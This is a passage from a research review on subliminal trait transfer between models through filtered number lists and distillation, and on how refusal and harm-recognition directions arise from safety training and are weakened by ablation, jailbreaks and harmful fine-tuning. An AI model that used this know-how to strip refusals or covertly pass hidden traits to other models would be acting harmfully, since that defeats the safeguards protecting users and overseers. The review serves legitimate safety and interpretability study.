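A steering vector is too simple to account for everything that students can learn. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a function that no pretraining text could contain. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, with all digits and task-related words removed. A student trained on these with soft labels explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. A steering vector optimised directly for the task matched the student on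 familiar inputs, but outside the training range it explained 11% of the variance, compared with the student's 29%. With hard labels, the student learned only the format of the answer.

The signal can also pass on traits similar to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that training on a teacher's numbers also raised the student's preference for colours similar to the teacher's preferred one, sometimes more than for the preferred colour itself.

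### Why the trait depends on a common origin

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not transfer between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues tested which shared properties matter by training students on numbers from teachers with different histories. They used small base models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median rise in preference among those students.

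| Teacher and student | Pythia: share above all controls | Pythia: median rise (points) | OLMo: share above all controls | OLMo: median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same random start, different data* | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different random start, same data* | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

(*For Pythia, "different data" means the same text in a different order. For OLMo, it means a different collection of text.)

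Transfer exceeded chance in every row, and also between Pythia and OLMo, where 14% of students beat all controls, with a median rise of 2.5 points. Transfer therefore does not require a common origin, but a common origin helps considerably. Even the small medians for unrelated models overstate the typical gain, because they exclude students that failed to beat the controls. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language ability.

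The theorem requires both models to have the same weights when distillation begins, so it does not cover the second row. The models in that row share an initialisation in the usual sense, which means they start pretraining from the same random weights. Two models that start this way but read the text in a different order have different weights by the end of pretraining. In OLMo, sharing the initial random weights gave no advantage over sharing the training text.

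Soft labels can transfer a preference between models without a common origin, but much of that transfer seems to depend on words with a shared meaning. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The teacher's probabilities include those for the word "bear", which means the same thing to every model that has it in its vocabulary. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of such words with a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens. When they excluded animal names, transfer between identical models dropped sharply but did not vanish, while there was almost no transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million one.

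A similar explanation may apply to phantom transfer, in which Draganov and colleagues passed preferences, such as a liking for the United Kingdom, to models from other families. Their teacher model answered ordinary instructions, and filters removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text, which human readers and language models could often identify.

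Number lists offer few such clues, so the signal must depend mainly on how a particular set of weights connects a preference with unrelated tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network for this reason. The teacher's connection between cats and certain numbers is arbitrary, but a student with the same weights shares it, so training on the numbers can give the student the preference.

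Two models can therefore share a concept whose side effects differ between them. Suppose adding the cat direction makes 87 more likely in one model and 412 more likely in another. Training the second model on lists with many 87s pushes it towards whatever direction raises 87 there, which may have nothing to do with cats. Blank and colleagues found evidence of this. Adding a model's own trait vector usually made it better at predicting numbers written by a copy of itself with the trait. But adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers Qwen wrote with the same traits.

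This is compatible with the success of some activation maps between model families, such as the one Sudakov and colleagues used to move a refusal direction from a Qwen model to a Llama model. The map translates between the two models' coordinates, while number lists contain only the teacher's outputs and no such translation. A mapped refusal direction also works without its small effects on unrelated tokens, as long as its main effect on refusals survives. In subliminal learning, by contrast, the student has only the small effects to learn from, because the filter removes visible signs of the main effect.

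Mapping the teacher's cat vector into a model from another family could test this explanation. If the explanation is right, the mapped vector should make that model favour cats, but it should not make the teacher's number lists much easier to predict.

Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher. Tang and colleagues compared checkpoints saved during Pythia's pretraining and found that the ability to pass on a preference develops separately from the ability to acquire one. Some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students. Swapping teacher and student could also change the strength of transfer considerably, even if the two models had the same size and architecture.

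### How much depends on the training set-up

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. In their experiments on Qwen and Gemma, transfer was weak at very low and very high adapter ranks, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. With 500,000 lists instead of 25,800, every rank they tested transferred it strongly, and so did full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures are closer to the upper end of the possible range than to a typical result.

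Limiting how far the student can adapt seems to help the transfer. At 10,000 lists, a student with a rank-256 adapter hardly acquired the preference, but adding a penalty on large weights raised the preference to about the level of a rank-8 student. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many free weights can memorise individual lists, while a restricted one has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as loving cats. As this explanation predicts, repeating the 10,000 lists for 40 passes did not substitute for new ones.

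Blank et al. reported that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight. But Tang et al. and Feng et al. both obtained it with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate, though Feng et al. also needed more distinct examples.

The student may also show the trait only in the context used in training. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using an opening instruction that named the student as ChatGPT. With a rank-8 adapter, the student's answers mentioned wolves 98% of the time under that instruction, but 1% of the time under the usual one, which names it as Qwen. In students trained with the usual instruction, most of the effect came from the early MLP layers at the word "Qwen". Turning the adapter on only at that word recovered most of the preference, while turning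 it on everywhere else recovered very little. A test could therefore miss an acquired trait if its opening instruction differs from the one used in training.

Researchers also disagree about which feature of the numbers carries the signal. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling numbers between replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. The random numbers retained 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, so how much of the signal frequency alone carries seems to depend on the model.

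Simple traits transfer more easily than complex ones when the teacher has only a hidden instruction. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of the four models it tested, and none for a statement such as "AI is superior to humans". Most demonstrations also use tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of inferring a vector from its faint effects on the text, since noise in the data can distort the recovered direction.

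### Distilling chosen concepts

Researchers can also use distillation to pass on concepts deliberately. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) train a student to match how strongly the teacher represents a set of concepts and how those concepts are related. They tested the method on image classifiers, not language models.

They first give each concept a recoverability score, which measures how much better a probe predicts the concept from the activations than a constant guess does:

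m = (error of the best constant guess) − (error of the fitted probe)

Dividing by the first error gives R², the share of the concept's variance that the probe explains. They then measure how much two concepts interfere by erasing one from the activations and calculating the fraction by which the other's score falls. If erasing fur reduces the score for stripes from 0.8 to 0.4, the interference in that direction is 0.5. They average the two directions and multiply by the lower of the two concepts' scores, so a link can never be stronger than either concept's score.

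The topological part summarises these numbers. For example, stripes, fur and water might have scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, with links of 0.3 between stripes and fur, 0.1 between fur and water, and 0.05 between stripes and water. As a threshold falls from 1 to 0, each concept appears as a separate group when the threshold reaches its score, and two groups merge when the threshold reaches a link between them. Fur appears at 0.6 and joins stripes at 0.3, and water appears at 0.5 and joins them at 0.1. The link of 0.05 has no effect because the groups have already merged. The summary is the list of threshold values at which groups appear and merge, and training brings the student's list closer to the teacher's.

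Rotating, stretching or shifting the activation space leaves the list unchanged, at least for one version of the measure, so the two models don't need matching coordinates, unlike in subliminal learning through numbers. The method requires access to the teacher's activations and a set of concepts to transfer. Pont and Garth extract these concepts automatically from the teacher.

The teacher was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows how well linear probes recovered 20 of the teacher's concepts from two kinds of student.

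| Training method | Smaller ResNet: R² (%) | Smaller ResNet: accuracy (%) | ShuffleNetV2: R² (%) | ShuffleNetV2: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 41.5 | 72.4 | 52.7 | 72.6 |
| Soft labels only | 54.1 | 73.4 | 66.6 | 74.6 |
| SPKD, which matches similarities between images | 54.5 | 73.0 | 67.6 | 76.0 |
| Topological method, 20 concepts | 60.1 | 73.6 | 66.7 | 75.0 |

The method raises recoverability by 5.5 points over the best alternative in the smaller ResNet, but SPKD does slightly better in ShuffleNetV2. Students trained without the teacher already represent many of its concepts, and soft labels alone add 12 to 14 points. Ordinary distillation therefore transfers much conceptual structure without anyone selecting it. Higher recoverability means that more of the concept is present in the student, but it doesn't show that the student uses it.

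Training directly on recoverability also makes a high score on the same concepts unsurprising, so Pont and Garth tested the smaller ResNet on sets of concepts they had extracted separately. With global concepts, which are taken from whole images, the method beat SPKD only on the set used in training. With local concepts, which are taken from small crops, it also did better on the other sets, by an average of 0.5 points for crops from a 2 × 2 grid and 1.4 points for a 4 × 4 grid. Local features such as textures may recur across many concepts, so learning one set would help with another. Pont and Garth also point out that the other methods may recover local concepts less well, which would leave more room for improvement.

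## What safety training adds to a base model

An aligned model starts as a copy of its base model, and further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so the two models tend to keep the same coordinates. Researchers can therefore look for a chat model's direction in its base model, or copy activations between them, without fitting a map. This avoids the problem in Huang and colleagues' first experiment, where the map could have supplied the concept. But developers also train chat models to follow instructions and hold conversations, so a difference between a base model and its chat version may have nothing to do with safety.

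### The refusal direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors at many layers and tokens, and kept the one that affected refusal most while changing little else. Ablating this direction in Llama 3 8B reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

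Ablation lowered accuracy on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than 1% on average. Every model did worse on the exception, TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes. Refusal in these models therefore depends heavily on a direction that most of their other abilities don't need.

Base models don't refuse by default, and may follow a question with another question. To test whether safety training created the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran four chat models and their base models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The base models' activations had high cosine similarity with the chat version's refusal direction on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones. The chat models showed much the same pattern. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety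 training repurposes it.

This result is better evidence that a base model represents harm than that it represents refusal. The direction comes from comparing harmful instructions with harmless ones, so a base model could show the same pattern just by distinguishing the two kinds of request. It could learn that distinction from ordinary text without any tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may represent "harm" or "danger".

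They also measured similarity in the base models without intervening on them. A stronger test would compute the difference in means in the base model and ablate the resulting direction in the chat model. If refusals disappeared, the chat model would be relying on a direction that existed before safety training.

### Refusals that one direction does not explain

Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which suggests that Arditi and colleagues' vector may combine the two. The chat models refused the harmful instructions but not the harmless ones, so a difference in means between the two sets can't separate harmfulness from refusal.

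Some of Arditi and colleagues' results also suggest that their direction isn't the whole mechanism. They removed it from several models and tested those models on 159 harmful requests, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request). Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content.

| Model without its refusal direction | Harmful answers, no system prompt | Harmful answers, default system prompt |
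|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 23% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63% | 4% |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 79% |

In Llama 2, the written instructions still prevented many harmful answers after the ablation, so they must work partly through something other than the ablated direction. Qwen 7B still gave harmful answers to 76% of the requests when given Llama 2's prompt, so the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the difference between the two families. A single direction therefore explains more of the safety behaviour in Qwen than in Llama 2.

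### Copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to investigate which part of the computation fine-tuning changes, which measuring a direction in both models doesn't show. The method runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and copies the output of selected components from the fine-tuned model into the base model. The base model then completes its computation. If its answers improve, the copied activations contain some of what fine-tuning added.

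The researchers studied a skill rather than safety. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on), and the model must complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. In the base model, LLaMA 7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads matched the whole model's accuracy when the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

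| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got at most 1% right. The original circuit therefore survives fine-tuning and works better afterwards, although it doesn't account for the whole gain. The arithmetic models' own circuits have about 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones, and the additional heads do the same kinds of work.

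Some heads in the circuit detect the position of the right object, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a final group uses it to fetch the object's name. Copying the final group's output from either arithmetic model into the base model raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy considerably.

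Prakash and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the final group of heads, but their experiment doesn't isolate that group's contribution. The output of these heads contains the chosen object, so it also reflects every improvement earlier in the fine-tuned model. Full recovery therefore shows only that the improvement is present by this stage. The gain from the heads that pass on the position shows that part of the improvement arises earlier. Transplanting only the final group's weights would test whether those heads had improved. The experiment does show that the base model can use the fine-tuned model's activations directly, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had moved the information to different directions.

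### Toxic components that stay in place

A similar comparison can show whether alignment removes an unwanted behaviour or leaves the mechanism behind it intact. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium to produce less toxic text using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred continuations more likely and rejected ones less likely than they were in the original model.

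Their analysis relies on writing the output of an MLP as a sum:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 pairs of a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The key determines which activations switch the pair on, the function σ determines how strongly, and the pair adds its value, scaled by that strength, to the residual stream. To find the pairs responsible for toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for values pointing in a similar direction to the probe. Many of these values raised the scores of insults or swear words.

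DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. It hardly changed the toxic keys and values, and mainly changed the activations that reach them. For example, if a toxic component has the key (1, 0) and receives the activation (2, 1), their dot product is 2 and the component switches on. If training makes earlier layers add (−2.5, 0), the activation becomes (−0.5, 1) and the dot product falls to −0.5, so the component contributes almost nothing even though its weights are the same.

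This shift is the sum of thousands of tiny contributions spread across layers. Lee and colleagues found that many values in earlier layers had moved slightly in the opposite direction to the shift in activations. This happens because GPT-2's activation function gives most inactive components a small negative strength instead of zero, so a change in one of their values enters the residual stream with its sign reversed. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and widely spread because DPO discourages the model from moving far from the original.

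Making seven of the toxic components easier to activate after DPO returned the toxicity score to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, so the components clearly still work. The result is weaker evidence that DPO reduces toxicity entirely by bypassing them, because the same change might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic. Testing the change on the original model would provide a baseline.

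GPT-2 medium is a small model that does not normally refuse requests, and toxicity here depends partly on individual words. Refusing a dangerous request may depend on other mechanisms.

### A signal added for unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied refusal more directly, using small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input specifies an operation and the material to apply it to. Whether the input is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "a bicycle" but not with "a bomb". The researchers first trained the models to carry out the operations, then to output a special null token for unsafe combinations. This let them measure the effect of safety training separately from that of instruction training.

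Let W be the first weight matrix of an MLP before safety training, and ΔW the change that safety training makes to it. Jain and colleagues found that ΔW responds much more strongly to unsafe inputs than to safe ones. Its output also lies mostly in directions that W cannot produce, known as the left null space of W.

The paper describes safety training as projecting unsafe inputs into a null space, which could suggest that the model erases them. An input x is erased if it lies in the ordinary null space, where Wx = 0. Jain and colleagues' measurements concern the left null space, and there W's output remains while ΔW adds something new to it. A small example shows the difference:

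W = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [0, 0]]  and  ΔW = [[0, 0], [0, 0], [0, 0.5]]

Suppose the first coordinate of an input represents its subject and the second how unsafe it looks. W copies both into its output, but its last row is zero, so its third output coordinate is always zero. ΔW reads only the second input coordinate and writes only to the third output.

| Input | Activation x | Before safety training, Wx | After, (W + ΔW)x |
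|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request | (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Unsafe request | (3, 2) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Disguised unsafe request | (3, 0.2) | (3, 0.2, 0) | (3, 0.2, 0.1) |

The unsafe request keeps its first two coordinates, so later layers still receive all the information they had before, plus a new signal they can use to trigger a refusal. The last row represents a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so ΔW hardly responded to them.

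A large overlap with the left null space is expected even by chance, because the first matrix of an MLP usually has more outputs than inputs. In GPT-2 medium it has 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so its left null space makes up at least three-quarters of the output dimensions. A random direction would therefore have about 87% of its length (√0.75) in the left null space. Jain and colleagues also tested a model that had received further instruction training instead of safety training. Its weight changes overlapped less with the left null space, and this comparison is better evidence for their account than the size of the overlap.

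Safety training also concentrated the variation among unsafe inputs along one axis. The largest singular value of their covariance matrix made up about 62% of the total, compared with 12% for safe inputs. If something similar happens in large chat models, it would help explain why Arditi and colleagues could suppress so many refusals with one direction.

Jain and colleagues found a similar separation between safe and unsafe inputs in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They compared pretrained models with chat models in those tests, so instruction training may have contributed to the result.

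Lee and colleagues describe safety training as shifting activations away from old components, while Jain and colleagues describe it as adding a new signal for certain inputs. The earlier abilities remain in both accounts, which may help explain why further training can weaken refusals so easily.

### Using the base model's autoencoder on the chat model

A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model allows a broader comparison. If it also reconstructs the chat model's activations well, the two models must represent most of the features in its dictionary similarly.

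In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested this on instruction-tuned models and found that a little further training could restore the autoencoder's accuracy where it did not transfer well. Results for later fine-tuning also depend on the model. An autoencoder from Mistral 7B remained reasonably accurate on a version fine-tuned for mathematics, but one from the first-generation Gemma 2B became much less accurate on a version fine-tuned for code. The average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned activations was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma. The two cases are not directly comparable, because the Gemma version was instruction-tuned before it was fine-tuned for code, while the Mistral version was fine-tuned directly from the base model.

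A failure like Gemma's can occur even when the base model's concepts remain, because shifting or rescaling the activations can be enough to make an autoencoder inaccurate. If most of the dictionary had become useless, repairing the autoencoder would usually take substantial compute. Training can also add concepts without making reconstruction much worse, since a new concept active on only a few tokens, such as a particular reason to refuse, would contribute little to the average error. The old dictionary has no entry for such a concept, so it can't be used to identify what is new.

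### One dictionary for both models

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, are designed to find these new concepts. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and assigns each dictionary entry j a single strength fⱼ. Each entry has a separate direction for each model:

h_base ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ d_base,ⱼ + b_base  and  h_chat ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ + b_chat

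If an entry helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues measure this by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

An entry whose vectors are equally long in the two models scores 0.5, one found only in the base model scores 0, and one found only in the chat model scores 1. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify entries that score at least 0.9 as "chat-only". Their standard crosscoder, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, produced 3,176 chat-only entries, but most were artefacts of the training penalty.

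### How the penalty creates false chat-only concepts

To keep the number of active entries low, the standard crosscoder adds a penalty to its reconstruction error:

λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖)

This penalty can remove a concept's base direction even when the base model represents the concept. Suppose that a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.5 to the base model's. If fⱼ and λ are both 1, the crosscoder chooses the lengths c and b that minimise

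(1 − c)² + c + (0.5 − b)² + b

The minimum is at c = 0.5 and b = 0, so the entry gets a Δ of 1 and looks chat-only, although the true lengths would give a Δ of 0.75. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

Minder and colleagues call the other artefact latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept with equal strength. The crosscoder can use one shared entry, with a direction of length 1 in each model, or one entry for the base model and another for the chat model. The penalty is 2λ in both cases, so training doesn't favour the shared entry. If the crosscoder splits the concept, the chat model's entry looks chat-only even though the base model represents the same concept. They found pairs of base-only and chat-only entries with a cosine similarity of 1.

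Their check for these artefacts, latent scaling, measures how much of an entry's chat direction is present in each model. For the base model, they find the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ − h_base‖²

over many tokens. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near zero means that the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the learned length is 0.5, so the base model needs a multiplier of 1 and the chat model a multiplier of 2. The ratio of 0.5 shows that the concept is half as strong in the base model, not absent from it.

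They then apply the check separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and to the reconstruction error. A concept lost through shrinkage shows up in the error, while a decoupled concept shows up in the reconstruction because other entries already account for it.

To address this, Minder and colleagues changed how the crosscoder limits the number of active entries. They used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries across a batch of texts, about 100 per token in their experiments. It doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so a weak base direction can remain. It also discourages decoupling, because a concept split between two entries takes up two of the limited places. The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer chat-only entries, but most passed both checks. Among its 3,176 entries with the highest Δ, more were specific to the chat model than in the standard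 crosscoder's set, whichever cut-off they used.

### What the corrected crosscoder finds in the chat model

Minder and colleagues then used a form of patching between the models to test whether these entries account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat contributions of selected entries, and ran the rest of the computation in the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the ordinary chat model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

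For nine tokens near the start of a reply, the half of the 3,176 entries with the highest Δ reduced the gap by 50%, and the other half reduced it by only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, a higher Δ gave no such advantage, so Δ becomes a useful measure once the artefacts are removed.

The dictionary still misses much of the difference between the models. Using all the entries reduced the gap by 78% for those early tokens but by 59% over whole replies, where replacing the base model's reconstruction error with the chat model's reduced it slightly more. A researcher who examined only the entries could therefore miss important changes.

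About 40% of the chat-only entries are active mainly on template tokens, which mark where the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at these tokens alone reduced the gap at least as much as the best half of the entries did. Little in the training of Gemma's base model would have taught it what these markers mean, so many chat-only entries may reflect the chat format rather than safety. Safety may still depend on the activations at these tokens. Minder and colleagues cite a finding by Leong and colleagues that refusals rely on information collected at template tokens.

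Other chat-only entries respond to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. Several concern refusal and have different triggers. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to prejudice. The prejudice entry activates strongly when a user says they dislike French people, but not when a user asks how to build a bomb.

These entries are further evidence that refusal involves more than one direction, but do not contradict Arditi and colleagues' ablation results. Separate triggers in the middle of the network could all feed into one direction that later layers use to produce a refusal. Activating each entry in turn, with and without Arditi and colleagues' direction ablated, would show whether the resulting refusals all depend on that direction.

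The entries also do not show that safety training created new concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different contexts. The base model might already have a direction for declining a request, learned from stories or emails in which people decline, and chat training might connect it to harmful prompts. The crosscoder could then label the entry chat-only because the base model does not activate that direction on those prompts.

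## What later fine-tuning does to harm recognition and refusal

A small amount of further training can undo much of a model's safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that even benign data can weaken refusals, though less than harmful data does. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B's chat model on 100 harmless list-writing tasks raised its harmfulness score from 0 to 56%, while 100 deliberately harmful examples raised it to 75%. The paper links the damage to similarity between the safety-training data and the later fine-tuning data. Models ended up as much as 10 points more harmful when the two were similar than when they were not.

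These scores measure only what the model writes. Testing whether it still recognises harm requires separate measurements of harmfulness and refusal inside the model.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token after it. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

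The exceptions were closer to requests of the same harmfulness at the last instruction token, and to requests that got the same response at the last template token. Deleting the template tokens also reduced refusals of harmful requests, from 100% to 85% in Llama 2 7B, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 8B and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 7B. This is weaker evidence than the exceptions because the deletion also makes the prompt unusual in other ways.

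Zhao and colleagues provide causal evidence using the question described earlier, whether a request could cause harm. They call this the reply-inversion test because a model that recognises harm should answer "certainly", while the answer that sounds like a refusal is "no". On harmful requests, pushing against the harmfulness direction produced "no", but pushing against the refusal direction did not. On harmless requests, pushing against the refusal direction tended to produce "certainly". The refusal direction therefore seems to act partly as a general tendency towards negative answers.

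The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but signals with a low cosine similarity at one layer can still affect each other in later layers. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) took directions for particular categories of harm and removed their overlap with general harmfulness at a given layer. Adding what remained could still strengthen the general harmfulness signal in later layers, even though it was orthogonal to that signal at the original layer.

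Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. They scored each request by how much closer its activation h at the last instruction token was to the harmful average than to the harmless one:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful mean) − cos(h, harmless mean)]

After fine-tuning, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed. Zhao and colleagues report a similar result for the refusal representation, which is harder to explain because the models had stopped refusing. Averaging over all layers could hide a large change in a few late ones. The change may also have been small because the training answers came from the same model with its refusals suppressed. Training on text that a model could already have produced probably changes it less than training on text from elsewhere.

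### How the two directions align across layers

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine peaked around layer 12 and was lowest in layers 20 to 28. The two directions are nearly parallel at layer 12, so a researcher who looked only there might conclude that the model has a single safety concept.

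One weakness of the measurement is that Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, reading activations at a different token for each direction. Their refusal direction therefore also separates harmful from harmless requests, and the peak at layer 12 may show that information about harm has reached both tokens. In late layers, the model uses the two activations to predict different next tokens, which alone could make the directions less similar.

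To check whether position explains the separation, Chua and colleagues also extracted directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. At layer 27, the harmfulness direction from prompts aligned with the one from replies, and so did the two refusal directions, while harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. This favours a real difference between the concepts. However, the evidence from replies is partly confounded, because the average activation on harmful replies enters the two reply directions with opposite signs, which by itself lowers their cosine similarity.

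Different jailbreaks suppressed different signals. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Reworded requests suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and the model complied even though the refusal direction was active, so activation along that direction is not sufficient for a refusal. Requests disguised as code suppressed both signals. Once the model was writing a harmful reply, the harmfulness signal was strong for persona prompts and reworded requests but weak for requests disguised as code.

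HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, is a training method that tries to make the two signals appear together. With p_harm and p_ref for a prompt's cosine with each direction, its loss on harmful prompts is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the value that both should reach. A corresponding loss pushes both below zero on harmless prompts, and Chua and colleagues apply the same idea to replies. They also train the model on written refusals.

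Jailbreaks succeeded against the resulting Llama model 9% of the time, compared with 43% before. Training on the same refusals without the added losses lowered the rate to 16%, so most of the improvement doesn't require coupling. The formula also doesn't make refusal depend on recognition, because each of its terms involves only one direction. Pushing the trained model along the harmfulness direction and measuring the refusal signal would test for a causal link. Any link the method does create is easy to break, since training on about 160 harmful examples undid the protection.

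### Refusals that don't involve harm

Models also decline questions they can't answer, and these refusals help show what a refusal direction contains. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, the model should refuse two prompts, one because it asks about something fictional or unsupported and the other because it involves a sensitive target. Each of these has a control on the same topic that the model should answer. The researchers kept only sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended.

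Subtracting each control from its counterpart gives one direction for refusals based on missing knowledge and another for refusals based on safety. The cosine similarity between them reached 0.70 to 0.79 between a quarter and halfway through the network. The safety direction cannot consist only of harm recognition, because a similar direction appears when the model declines a harmless question. This supports Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm recognition from refusal.

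Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along the line midway between them. That adds no evidence, because the figure follows from the cosine c:

share along the midpoint = √((1 + c) / 2)

Even two perpendicular directions would score 0.71.

Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate safety refusals from their controls, and it classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%, so it seems to rely more on signals specific to its own kind of refusal. In the last layer of a Llama model, the shared direction raises the scores of words such as "sorry", while the difference between the safety and knowledge directions separates words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers conclude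 that the model first commits to refusing and later specifies the reason.

This suggests a way to locate the damage from harmful fine-tuning. If training weakens the shared part, the model should also decline fewer questions it can't answer. If it weakens only the part specific to safety, the model should still decline those questions.

### Code models trained on harmful requests

The most detailed comparison of refusals and internal signals after harmful fine-tuning is *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that write code. The study used LoRA to fine-tune five open models on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with 52% of harmful coding requests on average, so their safety training was already weak in this area. Afterwards, they complied with 95%.

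The training requests did not need to involve code, so the damage extended beyond the subject of the training data. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, fine-tuning on general harmful examples did more damage than fine-tuning on either of two collections of harmful coding examples, and raised compliance to between 92 and 98% on the three test sets.

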